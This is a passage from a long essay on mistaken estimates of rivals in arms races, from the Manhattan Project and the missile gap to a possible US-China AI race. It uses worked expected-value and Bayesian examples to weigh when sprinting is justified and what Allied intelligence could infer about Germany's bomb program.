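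In the other example, the Soviet Union made the mistake. President Richard Nixon publicly announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders did not believe that the Americans were stopping. They thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Partly for that reason, they cheated on it themselves and ran the largest biological weapons program in history.

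### Whether Belfield chose cases that fit

All four cases are overestimates, and one reader complained that Belfield had built his advice on them while barely mentioning underestimates. The essay does include one underestimate. American officials estimated that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested its first on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Belfield also suggests that countries may have judged one another correctly in the competition to build Dreadnought battleships in the early 1900s.

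The Soviet bomb shows that a rival can be much closer than officials think, since the United States had underestimated how fast a follower could catch up. But it is not a simple argument for sprinting, because Soviet spies were copying the American crash program. The article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concludes that without that program, the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb so quickly. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years, and uses this to argue against people who expect AGI to give its first owner a lasting advantage.

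The Soviet biological weapons program can be an example of both overestimating and underestimating a rival. Soviet leaders overestimated the American threat, while any American who trusted them to keep the treaty underestimated the Soviet one. Intelligence can also be right about only part of a program. Zullo (2026), in *The Soviet space program as seen from Washington, 1964–1968*, reviewed declassified intelligence reports and found that analysts were very good at working out what the Soviet Union could not hide. They even knew that it had bought a cosmonaut-training centrifuge from Sweden. But they could not uncover the core of the program, which the Soviet Union took care to protect.

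Christian Ruhl, who was finishing a report on military uses of AI when the essay appeared, thought it suffered from hindsight because Belfield had not asked what would have happened if the scientists' worst fears had been correct. He thought people who are very unsure about a rival have no special reason to be skeptical. They should weigh the possible outcomes, one of which in 1942 was a murderous regime with the only atomic bombs in the world. He believed the scientists and American leaders had made the right decision.

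Belfield accepted much of this criticism. He agreed that his essay would be "quite clearly" inadequate as evidence of a general pattern, since he had not defined the full set of cases and had taken most of his material from two books. He had meant it as a cautionary tale for a machine learning researcher who knew little history to remember when a sprint began to look necessary. He said it was an open question how often countries overestimate their rivals, and he wanted someone to study it. He expected overestimates to be more common than underestimates, because fearful people prefer to be on the safe side and because armed forces and arms makers get more money when the threat looks large.

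A cautionary tale is enough to justify looking for evidence, which usually takes little effort compared with a sprint, but it cannot justify demanding high confidence that a rival is sprinting. How much proof to require depends partly on how often such fears turn out to be true, which Belfield says he does not know. If countries underestimate rivals as often as they overestimate them, a government that waited for high confidence would sometimes wait too long.

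To find out how often such judgments are wrong, a researcher would need a complete set of them, such as every American intelligence estimate of a new Soviet weapon from 1945 to 1991, whether or not the United States acted on it. The researcher would have to fix the list before comparing each estimate with later evidence. Otherwise the famous mistakes would dominate, because people write memoirs about needless races, while few remember an estimate that was about right.

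Each judgment would need separate scores for the rival's capability, effort and intention, since the missile forecasters did much better on the first than on the last. It would also need a date, because the fear of Germany fitted the facts far better in 1940 than in 1943. A rival may also give up because it sees that it cannot win, and the fear would then look like a false alarm even though the sprint had worked. That did not happen with Germany, whose officials made their decision before the American sprint had properly begun. Even a careful count would measure only how often each error occurs, and missing one real threat could do more harm than several unnecessary programs.

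### The missile gap as a comparison for AI

Belfield's fifth premise is only that a mistaken sprint toward AGI could happen, so it does not depend on how often such mistakes occur or require AI to closely resemble a bomb or a missile. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concluded that cautionary lessons can be useful even when AI and nuclear technology are not similar enough to justify copying a nuclear policy. The more important question is whether the conditions behind the earlier mistakes exist today.

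In 1957 many Americans took the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as proof that their country was falling behind. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares this with the reaction to a language model that the Chinese startup DeepSeek released in January 2025. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment".

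Bluffing may also be easier with AI than it was for Khrushchev with missiles. The article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake progress fairly easily and that others may then spend heavily to match abilities that do not exist. Satellites could eventually count missiles at a launch site, but software is harder to verify from outside.

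In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington constantly describe China as catching up or about to win. She thinks they mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. The Air Force made the second mistake when it based its predictions of Soviet production on what the factories could produce.

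Two articles from October 2026 compare the fear of Chinese AI with the missile gap. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people misread Beijing's capabilities when they believe China will win if American companies slow down. The other article appeared in *Foreign Policy*. According to a Russian-language summary by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, it begins with an Air Force prediction that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. It then suggests that Washington may now be making a more basic error by watching the wrong measure.

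American officials and companies track how capable the best models are. According to Foreign Policy, the Chinese government judges its success by how widely people and businesses use AI, at home and abroad, so China may be running in "a completely different race". In 1957 the Air Force was right to count Soviet missiles, but it got the number wrong. If Foreign Policy is right about China, even a perfectly accurate measure of the gap between American and Chinese models would not show what Beijing is trying to do.

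The article acknowledges a limit to the comparison. The best Chinese models are only a few months behind the leading American ones, according to figures it cites from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, while the Soviet Union in 1961 had a tenth as many ICBMs as the United States, and Germany never had a working reactor. Because China is so close, an American sprint against it would count as a misperceived race only if China is not sprinting. Chinese companies could also turn toward AGI much faster than Germany could have built the factories for a bomb, so relying on their present aims is riskier.

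## When assuming the worst about a rival is reasonable, and what it costs

The Americans who feared a German bomb in 1942 were wrong about Germany, but they were not necessarily wrong to start building their own. A false belief can still be justified by the evidence available at the time. Belfield warns about beliefs that turn out to be false. Defenders of the Manhattan Project usually reply that the fear was justified, or that a German bomb would have been so terrible that even an uncertain threat was reason enough to act.

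### The case for acting on the fear

General Groves gave the bluntest defense of assuming the worst. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes him as saying that, without "positive knowledge to the contrary", the Americans had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on an atomic program with the full support of their government and industry. "Any other assumption would have been unsound and dangerous," he said. This is a rule for planning, and Groves could have followed it even if he privately doubted that Germany was making such an effort.

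Otto Frisch, whose memorandum with Peierls started the British work, believed that Germans were probably working on a bomb. In a passage Ord quotes, Frisch explained that he did not drop the subject in 1940 because Britain and Germany were at war, the idea was fairly obvious, and some German scientists had very probably had it too. His inference was sensible but may have been wrong. Frisch and Peierls had realized that a uranium bomb must rely on fast neutrons, and Ord thinks the evidence suggests that the German project never considered such a bomb.

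Ruhl, who works at the charity Founders Pledge, defended the sprint on the grounds that a Nazi government with the first nuclear weapons might have dominated its region permanently or become a global superpower.

Ord also thinks it was reasonable to race to stop Hitler from having the only bomb. Germany had made a political commitment earlier than the United States and had enough industry. But he also describes a serious German weakness. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would win Nobel Prizes left soon after Hitler came to power, as did half of the German nuclear physicists whose work other scientists had been citing. The Allies knew this because many of the exiles were working for them. It should have lowered their estimate of Germany's chances, though not to zero, since Heisenberg and Hahn had stayed.

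People who assume the worst often call themselves conservative, but they can mean different things by the word. Ord writes that in 1939 Szilárd tried to persuade Fermi to keep the idea of a chain reaction secret. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilárd thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would work and take precautions. Ord noticed the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where developers "conservatively" assumed slow progress and safety experts "conservatively" assumed fast progress. In an argument about racing, someone who assumes the worst about the rival will want to speed up out of caution, while someone who assumes the worst about the technology will want to slow down for the same reason.

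### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't estimate the odds in 1942 or today. Suppose that a rival's victory would do a country 100 units of harm. The rival can win only if it sprints, and it will win if it sprints unopposed. The country can sprint too, which would do it 10 units of harm but prevent 80% of the rival's victories. The probability that the rival is sprinting is p.

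1. If the country does not sprint, its expected cost is 100p.
2. If it sprints, it pays 10 for certain and still loses in 20% of the cases where the rival is sprinting. Its expected cost is 10 + 20p.
3. Sprinting is better when 100p is greater than 10 + 20p, which means that 80p must be greater than 10. The threshold is therefore p = 12.5%.

At p = 30%, the expected loss is 30 without a sprint and 16 with one, so the country should sprint. At p = 2%, the losses are 2 and 10.4, so it should not. A government can thus be right to sprint even when it thinks the rival probably isn't sprinting, though at p = 30% it should expect the sprint to prove unnecessary seven times out of ten. Ruhl's argument has this form, which explains why Belfield's demand for high confidence is too strict when a sprint does little harm.

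If haste raises the risk of a disaster with the technology itself, so that the full loss from sprinting is 40, then sprinting is worthwhile only if 80p is greater than 40, and the threshold rises to 50%. At p = 30%, sprinting has an expected loss of 46, compared with 30 for not sprinting, so the same evidence about the rival now supports not sprinting.

The example also gives a value for finding out the truth. A government that knew for certain what its rival was doing would sprint only when the rival did:

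- **If a sprint costs 10,** the informed government pays 10 + 20 = 30 when the rival is sprinting, which happens 30% of the time, and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost is 9. Without the information, the best choice was to sprint, at an expected cost of 16, so the information is worth 7.
- **If a sprint costs 40,** the informed government pays 40 + 20 = 60 in 30% of cases, for an expected cost of 18. Without the information, the best choice was not to sprint, at an expected cost of 30, so the information is worth 12.

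| | Sprint costs 10 | Sprint costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint if p is above | 12.5% | 50% |
| Expected cost of not sprinting at p = 30% | 30 | 30 |
| Expected cost of sprinting at p = 30% | 16 | 46 |
| Expected cost with certain knowledge | 9 | 18 |
| Value of certain knowledge | 7 | 12 |

The information prevents needless sprints when sprinting is cheap and shows when an expensive sprint is worthwhile. It is most valuable when the decision is close. With the cheap sprint, certain knowledge would be worth 8.75 at the threshold of p = 12.5%, but only 1.4 at p = 2% and 1 at p = 90%.

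Groves's rule amounts to treating p as 100%. If p is actually 30%, the rule leads to the right decision when the sprint has a small downside, but the wrong one when the downside is large. Assuming the worst is a reasonable shortcut when the precaution's downside is small compared with the threat, but it becomes unreliable when the precaution is itself dangerous.

The example treats the rival's choice as fixed, but a sprint can provoke the rival into sprinting too. In formal models of races, each side can respond to the other.

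### Changing course when the evidence changes

A government that rightly starts the cheap sprint at p = 30% should reconsider if new evidence lowers p to 2%. Groves's rule allows for this, since it applied only until he had positive knowledge to the contrary.

It can still make sense for a government to finish a sprint that would not be worth starting, because it cannot get back the money it has already spent. If only 1 of the original 10 units of cost remains, and finishing would still provide all the protection, the threshold falls to 1.25%. The United States was partly in this position when the Alsos mission reported in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb. By Ord's figures, 51% of all the spending fell in 1944.

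This argument applies only to money already spent. If 30 of the 40 units in the expensive sprint come from the danger of completing the technology, that danger remains after all the money is spent. The threshold is then still 37.5%, and at p = 2% the government should stop. An AI sprint would be like this if its main danger came from the finished system.

Belfield, replying to a reader of *Are you really in a race?*, says that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. He points to the Soviet biological weapons program, which created a large group of officials, officers and industrial managers with a stake in its growth. They lobbied for it and influenced how Soviet leaders saw the need for such weapons. The United States had closed its own program, and no comparable group remained there to argue for restarting it.

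Another difficulty is deciding who should judge the evidence. Robert Furman, the Manhattan Project's chief of foreign intelligence, was also Groves's assistant, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The project existed because of the German threat, and it was also helping to judge whether that threat was real. Furman said the project "was built on fear". People in that position have a reason to demand very strong proof before concluding that the danger has passed.

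Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests how a government AGI project could keep the option of stopping. Its leaders would regularly assess whether they were on track to control systems more intelligent than people. Before each new stage of development, the technical staff would have to convince a supermajority of a board of experts that it was safe to continue. A "geopolitics division" would track rivals' progress, but it would sit inside the project, much as Furman's office did. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to separate the people who measure technical risks from those who manage them, and the same separation would make sense for estimates of rivals' progress.

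Ignorance about a rival can also lead to dangerous work that nobody had planned. After Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942, American scientists realized the radioactive material from a reactor could be used as a poison. They knew little about the German project and feared Germany might have had a working reactor for years. By the middle of 1943, according to Ord, some of the leading atomic scientists were frightened enough to begin theoretical work on such a weapon. They identified the isotopes that would be easiest to make and most harmful inside the body, and studied how to spread them. They dropped the idea after concluding that Germany was unlikely to use this method.

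But better information does not always slow a race. Ord thinks that if the Americans had known more about the German work before 1942, they would probably have moved faster, because the two sides were then close. He also thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its project in 1942 if it had known what the Americans were doing.

### What the Manhattan Project cost

The American bomb program cost $1.83 billion through August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Ord puts this at 0.75% of one year's GDP. The United States spent about three times as much on tanks during the war, and almost that much on clothing.

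The Manhattan Project used about 220,000 person-years of labor. Poor working conditions led many workers to leave, so about 500,000 people worked on it in total. Scientists were a small part of the expense, but they were the hardest people to replace, and other wartime projects, such as radar, also needed them.

Haste made the project more expensive. Managers usually pursued several methods at once rather than waiting to see which was best. Separating uranium-235 took about 60% of the budget, three times the cost of the plutonium plant, and produced fewer bombs. The project also gave up on centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it. Small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made them work after the war with existing engineering techniques, and they were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. The Americans might have discovered this in a slower program.

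Even with this waste, the money was a small price for protection against a German bomb, so in money alone the Manhattan Project resembles the cheap sprint in the example. A more serious consequence was that the nuclear age began earlier, by perhaps a decade in Belfield's estimate, though six to eight years is also plausible.

Ord writes that before 1945, no government knew for certain that a bomb was possible or how much it would take to build one. A government that spent too little would lose the money and get nothing, so there was a strong reason to hesitate. Hiroshima removed the doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its program. From this and the success of Soviet spying, Ord concludes that the atomic scientists' technical work did a lot to hasten the Soviet bomb and the Cold War.

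### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The scientists also had to consider a danger far worse than losing the war. In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, led a group studying whether a fission bomb could set off a much larger explosion by fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. The physicist Edward Teller noticed that either kind of bomb would produce heat never before seen on earth. In theory, this heat could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water that would spread around the world.

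According to Ord, some of the group did not take the idea seriously, but Oppenheimer reported it to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton had been alarmed about a German bomb that June, but he later recalled that he still thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of ending humanity.

The scientists immediately did further calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible and had seemed possible only because Teller had made very conservative assumptions. On this account, they began with the worst case and abandoned it when they learned more, so they did not go ahead believing that the bomb might burn the atmosphere. They did accept the risk that their calculation contained a mistake.

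Ord thinks they took this risk under poor conditions. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the scientists had a strong reason to want a reassuring answer. He suggests the project could have asked one team to make the best possible case against proceeding and another to work through the problem independently. He also questions whether a handful of scientists from one country had the right to decide for everyone else that the check was good enough.

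Ord cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to show that such experts can be badly wrong. Scientists at Los Alamos expected a 5-megaton explosion, but the bomb produced three times as much. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the form they were counting on. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the earlier calculation should have been below 1%, and he is not sure that it was.

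The comparison has limits, because being wrong by a factor of three would not matter if the 1942 calculation had shown that the air was very far from igniting. But in 1954 the scientists overlooked an important reaction. A large safety margin gives less protection against that kind of error than against imprecise figures, and an independent team would have had some chance of catching it.

There was a related worry in Germany. One reason Belfield gives for Germany not sprinting is that Heisenberg could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. In Speer's account, which Ord quotes, the concern was an unstoppable fission chain reaction rather than fusion in the air. Speer recalled that Hitler was not pleased by the thought that the earth might become "a glowing star" under his rule, but sometimes joked about it and expected it to be a long way off. Speer's account is weak evidence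 that fear of a catastrophe affected the decision, because the physicists had also told him that a bomb would take years.

If Teller's first calculation had been right, beating Germany to the bomb would not have made Americans safe, because a German test could have destroyed the world as easily as an American one. The Americans would have had good reason to share the calculation with Germany.

### What a worst-case assumption could cost in AI

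Many opponents of a race to superintelligence think it carries this kind of shared danger. Researchers do not yet know how to ensure that a highly capable AI system pursues the goals its developers intend, a difficulty they call the alignment problem. If people lost control of a superintelligent system, the harm might spread beyond the country that built it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that developers can build AGI faster if they ignore safety. A race would leave less time, money and staff for alignment work. Even responsible developers might cut corners on safety for fear of what a rival would do with a decisive lead.

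Competition already appears to be weakening safety rules. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that Anthropic's safety policy then allowed the AI developer to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. These examples do not show how much of the pressure comes from China, since American companies also compete with one another. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single government project could set one standard for when to pause, without pressure from competing American companies. But it would still face foreign rivals, and if its safety tests were inconclusive, fear of those rivals could lead its leaders to accept some risk of catastrophe.

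A race would also make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety, and its secrecy would limit public debate about the risks. Some cooperation could survive, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries could share solutions to the alignment problem for the same reason.

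Compton thought defeat by the Nazis would be better than any chance of human extinction. But Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control because falling behind seems intolerable.

Nobody knows how large that risk is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that AI systems that seek power would emerge by 2043. In a review the same year, the researcher Rose Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such systems were a large threat to human survival or that they posed none. People who expect alignment to be easy will see an AI sprint as the low-risk one in the example, and people who expect it to be hard will see it as the high-risk one, so the two groups can disagree about whether to race even if they agree about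 China.

### The cost of waiting

Supporters of a sprint can reply that waiting for better evidence is also risky, because a country that starts late may be unable to catch up. Suppose that p is 30% and that a government could learn for certain what its rival was doing by waiting a year. A sprint started then would prevent only 50% of the rival's victories, instead of the 80% it would prevent if started now.

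With the less dangerous sprint, waiting has an expected loss of 18, because in 30% of cases the government loses 10 by sprinting and still expects to lose another 50. Sprinting at once has an expected loss of 16, so the hawks are right that the government should not wait. With the more dangerous sprint, the expected loss is 27 for waiting, 46 for sprinting at once and 30 for never sprinting, so waiting is best. The hawks' argument against waiting therefore depends on first showing that the sprint itself is not very dangerous.

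Supporters can also argue that p is higher for China than for Germany, because Chinese companies are already close behind. If a rival could begin a sprint quickly, a government has to consider both the chance that the rival is sprinting now and the chance that it will start before the government can respond. This is a good reason to raise the estimate, but capability alone cannot establish how likely a sprint is, as the missile gap showed. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence.

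Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues say this holds only if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and the American government then cares enough about safety to slow down. They see little sign of such concern in the current administration.

Some of their objections would apply less to a different administration, but a lead gives a country extra time only if it is willing to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse considers it essential to prevent authoritarian states from using AI to dominate the world, yet wants the leaders of an American project to be ready to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if they find they cannot do it safely. They would then have to rely on diplomacy with the rival they had been trying to beat.

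## What the Allies could learn about the German program

Reliable news that Germany had given up on a wartime bomb would have been most useful in the second half of 1942, before the United States had committed most of the money for its own bomb. American leaders did not have that news. They came to doubt the German threat during 1944 but could not rule it out until the spring of 1945.

### Estimates made without evidence

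In June 1942 the chemist Harold Urey, who had discovered heavy water, estimated for Vannevar Bush when Germany would have a plant for separating uranium-235. *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, quotes his reasoning (Houghton, 2013). Urey had no information from Germany and based his estimate on the American timetable. He assumed that the Germans worked as efficiently as the Americans and had started a year earlier. He expected an American plant to take two years, so a German one could be running by the summer of 1943.

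The news that did arrive was often wrong. That same month Szilárd warned that Germany might already have achieved a chain reaction. He had heard this from a friend in Switzerland, who had heard it from a German physicist's son, who had heard it from his father. Newspapers were also unreliable. *The Nazi Atomic Bomb* (Preston, 2016) quotes an American press report from May 1940 claiming that every German scientist in the field had been ordered to drop all other research.

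A plant making bomb material would need a great deal of electricity, so Bush looked for places in Germany where the power supply had grown unusually fast. He had given up by September 1942 because Germany had plenty of power and could run a secret plant from the existing grid. The lack of a suspicious new power station was therefore not evidence either way.

On 15 December he reported to the vice president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff that "almost no real information is available." He guessed that Germany might be six months or a year ahead. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants thirteen days later.

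The Allies had trouble learning about the German program partly because their spies and physicists knew nothing about each other's fields. In late 1942 two émigré physicists, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, proposed kidnapping Heisenberg when he came to lecture in Zurich. They had first thought of sending someone to talk to him, but questions about a bomb would have revealed that the Allies were interested in one. Their superiors rejected the kidnapping.

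Groves had the same problem after September 1943, when the army put him in charge of all foreign atomic intelligence. If he searched too openly, the Germans might guess why. When American bombers attacked the heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway that November, other bombers hit targets across western and northern Europe to disguise the purpose of the raid.

### What there was to watch

Robert Furman, who ran this work for Groves, asked the project's scientists what a German bomb program would look like from outside. Oppenheimer gave him a list of leading German physicists and told him to find out where they were. He also suggested following purchases of uranium, graphite and heavy water, and testing rivers for radioactivity downstream of any suspicious plant, since a large reactor would need cooling water. Furman asked other agencies about factories that took in large amounts of raw material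 and shipped almost nothing out.

German physics journals were the easiest source for the Allies to get because they came through neutral countries. They still carried articles on atomic physics and isotope separation, subjects that American censors kept out of print. The simplest explanation was that Germany did not consider the work militarily important. According to Houghton, American analysts instead concluded that the Germans were publishing to make the Allies think Germany had given up.

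The British scientific intelligence chief R. V. Jones is supposed to have interpreted the same journals correctly. According to *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (Watson, 2018), Jones noticed that some fission papers described work done in 1940 and 1941 but were submitted only between February and April 1942. He inferred that Germany had kept the work secret while it hoped for a bomb and released it after losing that hope. The dates fit well with the army's review of February 1942, but Watson's article is a popular summary of his own book and cites no documents for the claim.

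The British had been tracking individual physicists since 1940. They checked German university course lists to see which of the important ones were teaching, because a physicist who lectured every week was probably not running a secret factory elsewhere. By the end of 1943 they could account for Heisenberg's movements more easily than one would expect if Germany had a crash program. Tony Calvert, whom Groves sent to London in January 1944, eventually found recent addresses for most of the scientists on the American list.

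Contrary evidence came from the best-placed witness, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, whom Heisenberg had visited in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Bohr escaped and reached the United States in December 1943, where Furman questioned him. Houghton assumes Bohr told Furman what he later wrote in unsent letters, that Heisenberg had given him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Heisenberg gave a very different account after the war, and historians still disagree about what he said and why he went. For Furman's purposes, the dispute mattered less than the date of the visit, because even a perfect recollection would describe Germany before the decisions of 1942.

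Purchases of materials were just as easy to misread. The Allies knew that Germany was accumulating heavy water, which The New York Review of Books counts among the disquieting hints they had in 1943. But a heavy-water reactor can be a step toward plutonium or just an experiment. The water's destination was a better clue, because a country preparing to make plutonium in quantity would have been sending it to one large site. Watson reports that a Norwegian at Vemork told the resistance in 1942 that all shipments were going to a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig.

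The uranium figures were more alarming. In September 1944 a manager at the Belgian mining company Union Minière told American investigators that Germany had taken more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium since 1940. Before the war, Germany had bought less than a ton a month. Yet German industry made only about 14 tons of uranium metal during the war, so anyone who judged the program by its stockpile would have greatly overestimated it.

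### Whether Britain knew in 1942

Britain had an agent who might have reported Germany's decision not to build a bomb within days. Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist, worked for a scientific publisher in Berlin and knew many of the physicists. According to Watson, he attended an informal gathering of physicists just after the meeting with Speer in June 1942, heard about the decision, and flew to Oslo to get word to London.

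If this is true, British intelligence had the most important fact about the German program half a year before Roosevelt's approval. Lustig's *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* traces the story to *The Griffin*, a 1986 book by Arnold Kramish, and calls its revelations "understandably, thinly documented." Independent evidence is hard to get. In 1986 the US government removed fifteen letters between Rosbaud and Samuel Goudsmit from a library and placed them under classification review. Rosbaud's family later sued MI6, the British secret service, for his file, but MI6 would not confirm that it had one. Lustig therefore leaves open whether the Allies knew in 1942.

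Watson goes much further, claiming that Britain knew for more than a year that Germany would have no bomb. He says it deliberately let the Americans keep working without telling them this, partly to protect its sources and partly because some officials wanted an Allied bomb regardless. This is hard to reconcile with Britain's raids on the Vemork plant. In November 1942 it sent commandos by glider to destroy the plant, and nearly all of them died in the crashes or were shot by the Germans. It sent another team in February 1943. The raids suggest that Britain was less sure than Watson thinks, though a government might also take such risks in case Germany changed its mind. According to Houghton, British intelligence could not connect the German scientists and materials to any large industrial effort, and kept looking for a connection for the rest of the war.

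Rosbaud's report also probably would not have stopped the American project. It would have been one spy's account of a single decision that Germany could have reversed. When the British offered a much better supported conclusion eighteen months later, Groves declined to rely on it.

### How the American view changed

According to Wellerstein's *Heisenberg's Dresden story* (2013), Bush was still telling Roosevelt in August 1943 that Germany might be ahead, and that the United States might have to endure the first atomic attacks before it could respond.

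By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German work was making no real progress toward a bomb, because they had seen no sign of construction on the scale one required. They told the Americans. Groves wrote to the senior British officer in Washington in January 1944 that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely. But he would not treat the question as settled while Germany seemed to have enough uranium and nobody had explained what its scientists' early interest had led to.

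The change shows in what Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress. In February 1944 he said that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, and in June he said that it had been in one. By then he was using the German threat to justify money already spent.

Groves still wanted proof, so the Alsos mission went to look for it. Its first expedition, to Italy in December 1943, found little. Its leaders entered Paris on 25 August 1944 behind the first French tanks and that afternoon reached the laboratory of Frédéric Joliot-Curie, France's leading nuclear physicist. He told them that the Germans had made little progress on uranium. German scientists had worked in his laboratory during the occupation, but Goudsmit concluded that Joliot-Curie knew nothing about what was happening in Germany.

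The answer came from Strasbourg, where the Germans had set up a physics institute. Alsos found several of its scientists in the city hospital, disguised as medical staff. They refused to talk, but they had left their letters behind. The letters were mostly gossip between colleagues and weren't secret, but Goudsmit could follow them because he knew the physics and many of the people. He learned that Germany had not separated a useful amount of uranium-235 and still had no working reactor in August 1944. He judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940. Historians often date his conclusion to late November, but in Houghton's chronology he did not reach Strasbourg until 3 December.

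Bush put the finding to immediate use when Eisenhower's chief of staff asked him whether the Allies should hurry their attack on Germany, accepting heavier casualties, to finish the war before a German bomb was ready. Bush replied that Eisenhower could take another two years if he needed them.

Later that month the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime spy agency, sent Moe Berg to a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. The lecture was on an unrelated part of theoretical physics. At dinner afterwards Heisenberg said that Germany had all but lost the war, and Berg left him alone.

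Houghton writes that this "permanently dispelled" any remaining doubt, but his own evidence is less conclusive. In March 1945 Groves reported only that the Strasbourg papers tended to confirm that the Germans were behind. The same month Gerard Kuiper, an astronomer with Alsos, wrote in a letter that the Allies could still lose the war "if certain high explosives are developed in time." Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), a compilation that argues the German program was much more advanced than most historians accept, prints the letter as evidence that Alsos members still feared a German bomb. Kuiper does not mention an atomic weapon, but the letter is reasonable evidence of that fear, though not of the bomb's existence.

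When the Allies knew there was no German bomb depends on how much certainty is required. By January 1944 Groves thought a German bomb was unlikely, and by December his investigators had documents showing that there was none. By the end of the war in Europe, he had control of the last German laboratories and scientists. The news had spread at Los Alamos by the end of 1944, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left. The Alsos mission grew in early 1945, and Houghton thinks its main purpose by then was to keep German uranium and physicists away from the Soviet Union.

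### What silence can show

For most of the war, the Allies' strongest evidence about a German bomb program was their failure to find one. They would have found nothing if Germany had no program, but also if it had one and hid it well. Finding nothing favors one explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the other.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst initially gives a secret German program a 50% chance. He thinks fission papers would still appear in the journals 10% of the time if there were a program, through carelessness or as a trick, and 60% of the time if there were not.

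- If papers appear, the probability of a program falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%.
- If none appear, it rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), or about 69%.

If he had thought papers equally likely in both cases, neither result would have moved him from 50%. Whatever numbers he chooses, his estimates after the two results, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to his starting estimate, so if silence would make him more worried, publication must make him less worried.

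The American analysts broke this rule. They took the shortage of news about German uranium work as a sign of great secrecy and the published papers as a sign of deception, so neither could reassure them. Deception was possible, and the 10% in the example allows for it. That possibility made the papers weaker evidence against a German bomb program, but they could be evidence for one only if Germany was more likely to publish when it had a program to hide.

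Reading the journals correctly might not have changed the decision to build a bomb, because a 14% chance of a German program is still slightly above the 12.5% at which the cheaper sprint in the earlier example was worthwhile. But a correct reading would have given officials a reason to keep looking and to believe the British sooner.

Silence in the Western journals was much more informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. As Wellerstein recounts, nobody had even cited Flerov's own paper on the spontaneous fission of uranium-238. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans must be working on a secret nuclear program. Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics in 1939, and without a reason for secrecy somebody would have kept writing about it. Radar and other war work had taken many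 physicists away from their research, but that would more likely have reduced the number of papers than ended publication. The same comparison of explanations applies to AI laboratories that publish less than they used to, though commercial secrecy is a more obvious explanation in their case.

Flerov could compare the silence with a known level of activity. The Americans had no such baseline for Germany until their own project grew. They learned from building Oak Ridge and Hanford how large a production program had to be and how hard it would be to miss from the air. After that, finding no such plants in Germany was good evidence that there were none. The British had made essentially the same argument in 1943.

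Groves resisted drawing conclusions from the missing factories because the Germans might have found an easier method. Oppenheimer told Furman that the Germans might separate uranium "in [a] kitchen sink," and Groves feared that they would save time on plutonium by exposing prisoners to radiation. If a shortcut existed, a bomb program could be small enough to hide, and the missing factories would be much weaker evidence against one. This objection was fair in 1943, when the methods were new, but it could be raised indefinitely, because no search can rule out a method that nobody has thought of.

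The Allies learned a good deal about the V-1 and V-2 weapons, which made the lack of similar news about a bomb harder to interpret. Watson finds this absence "starkly revealing." Houghton reports that it frightened the Americans, who thought that Germany must be guarding the bomb even more closely. Both readings gave the comparison too much weight, because people on the ground could watch a missile's test flight but nothing comparable in uranium research.

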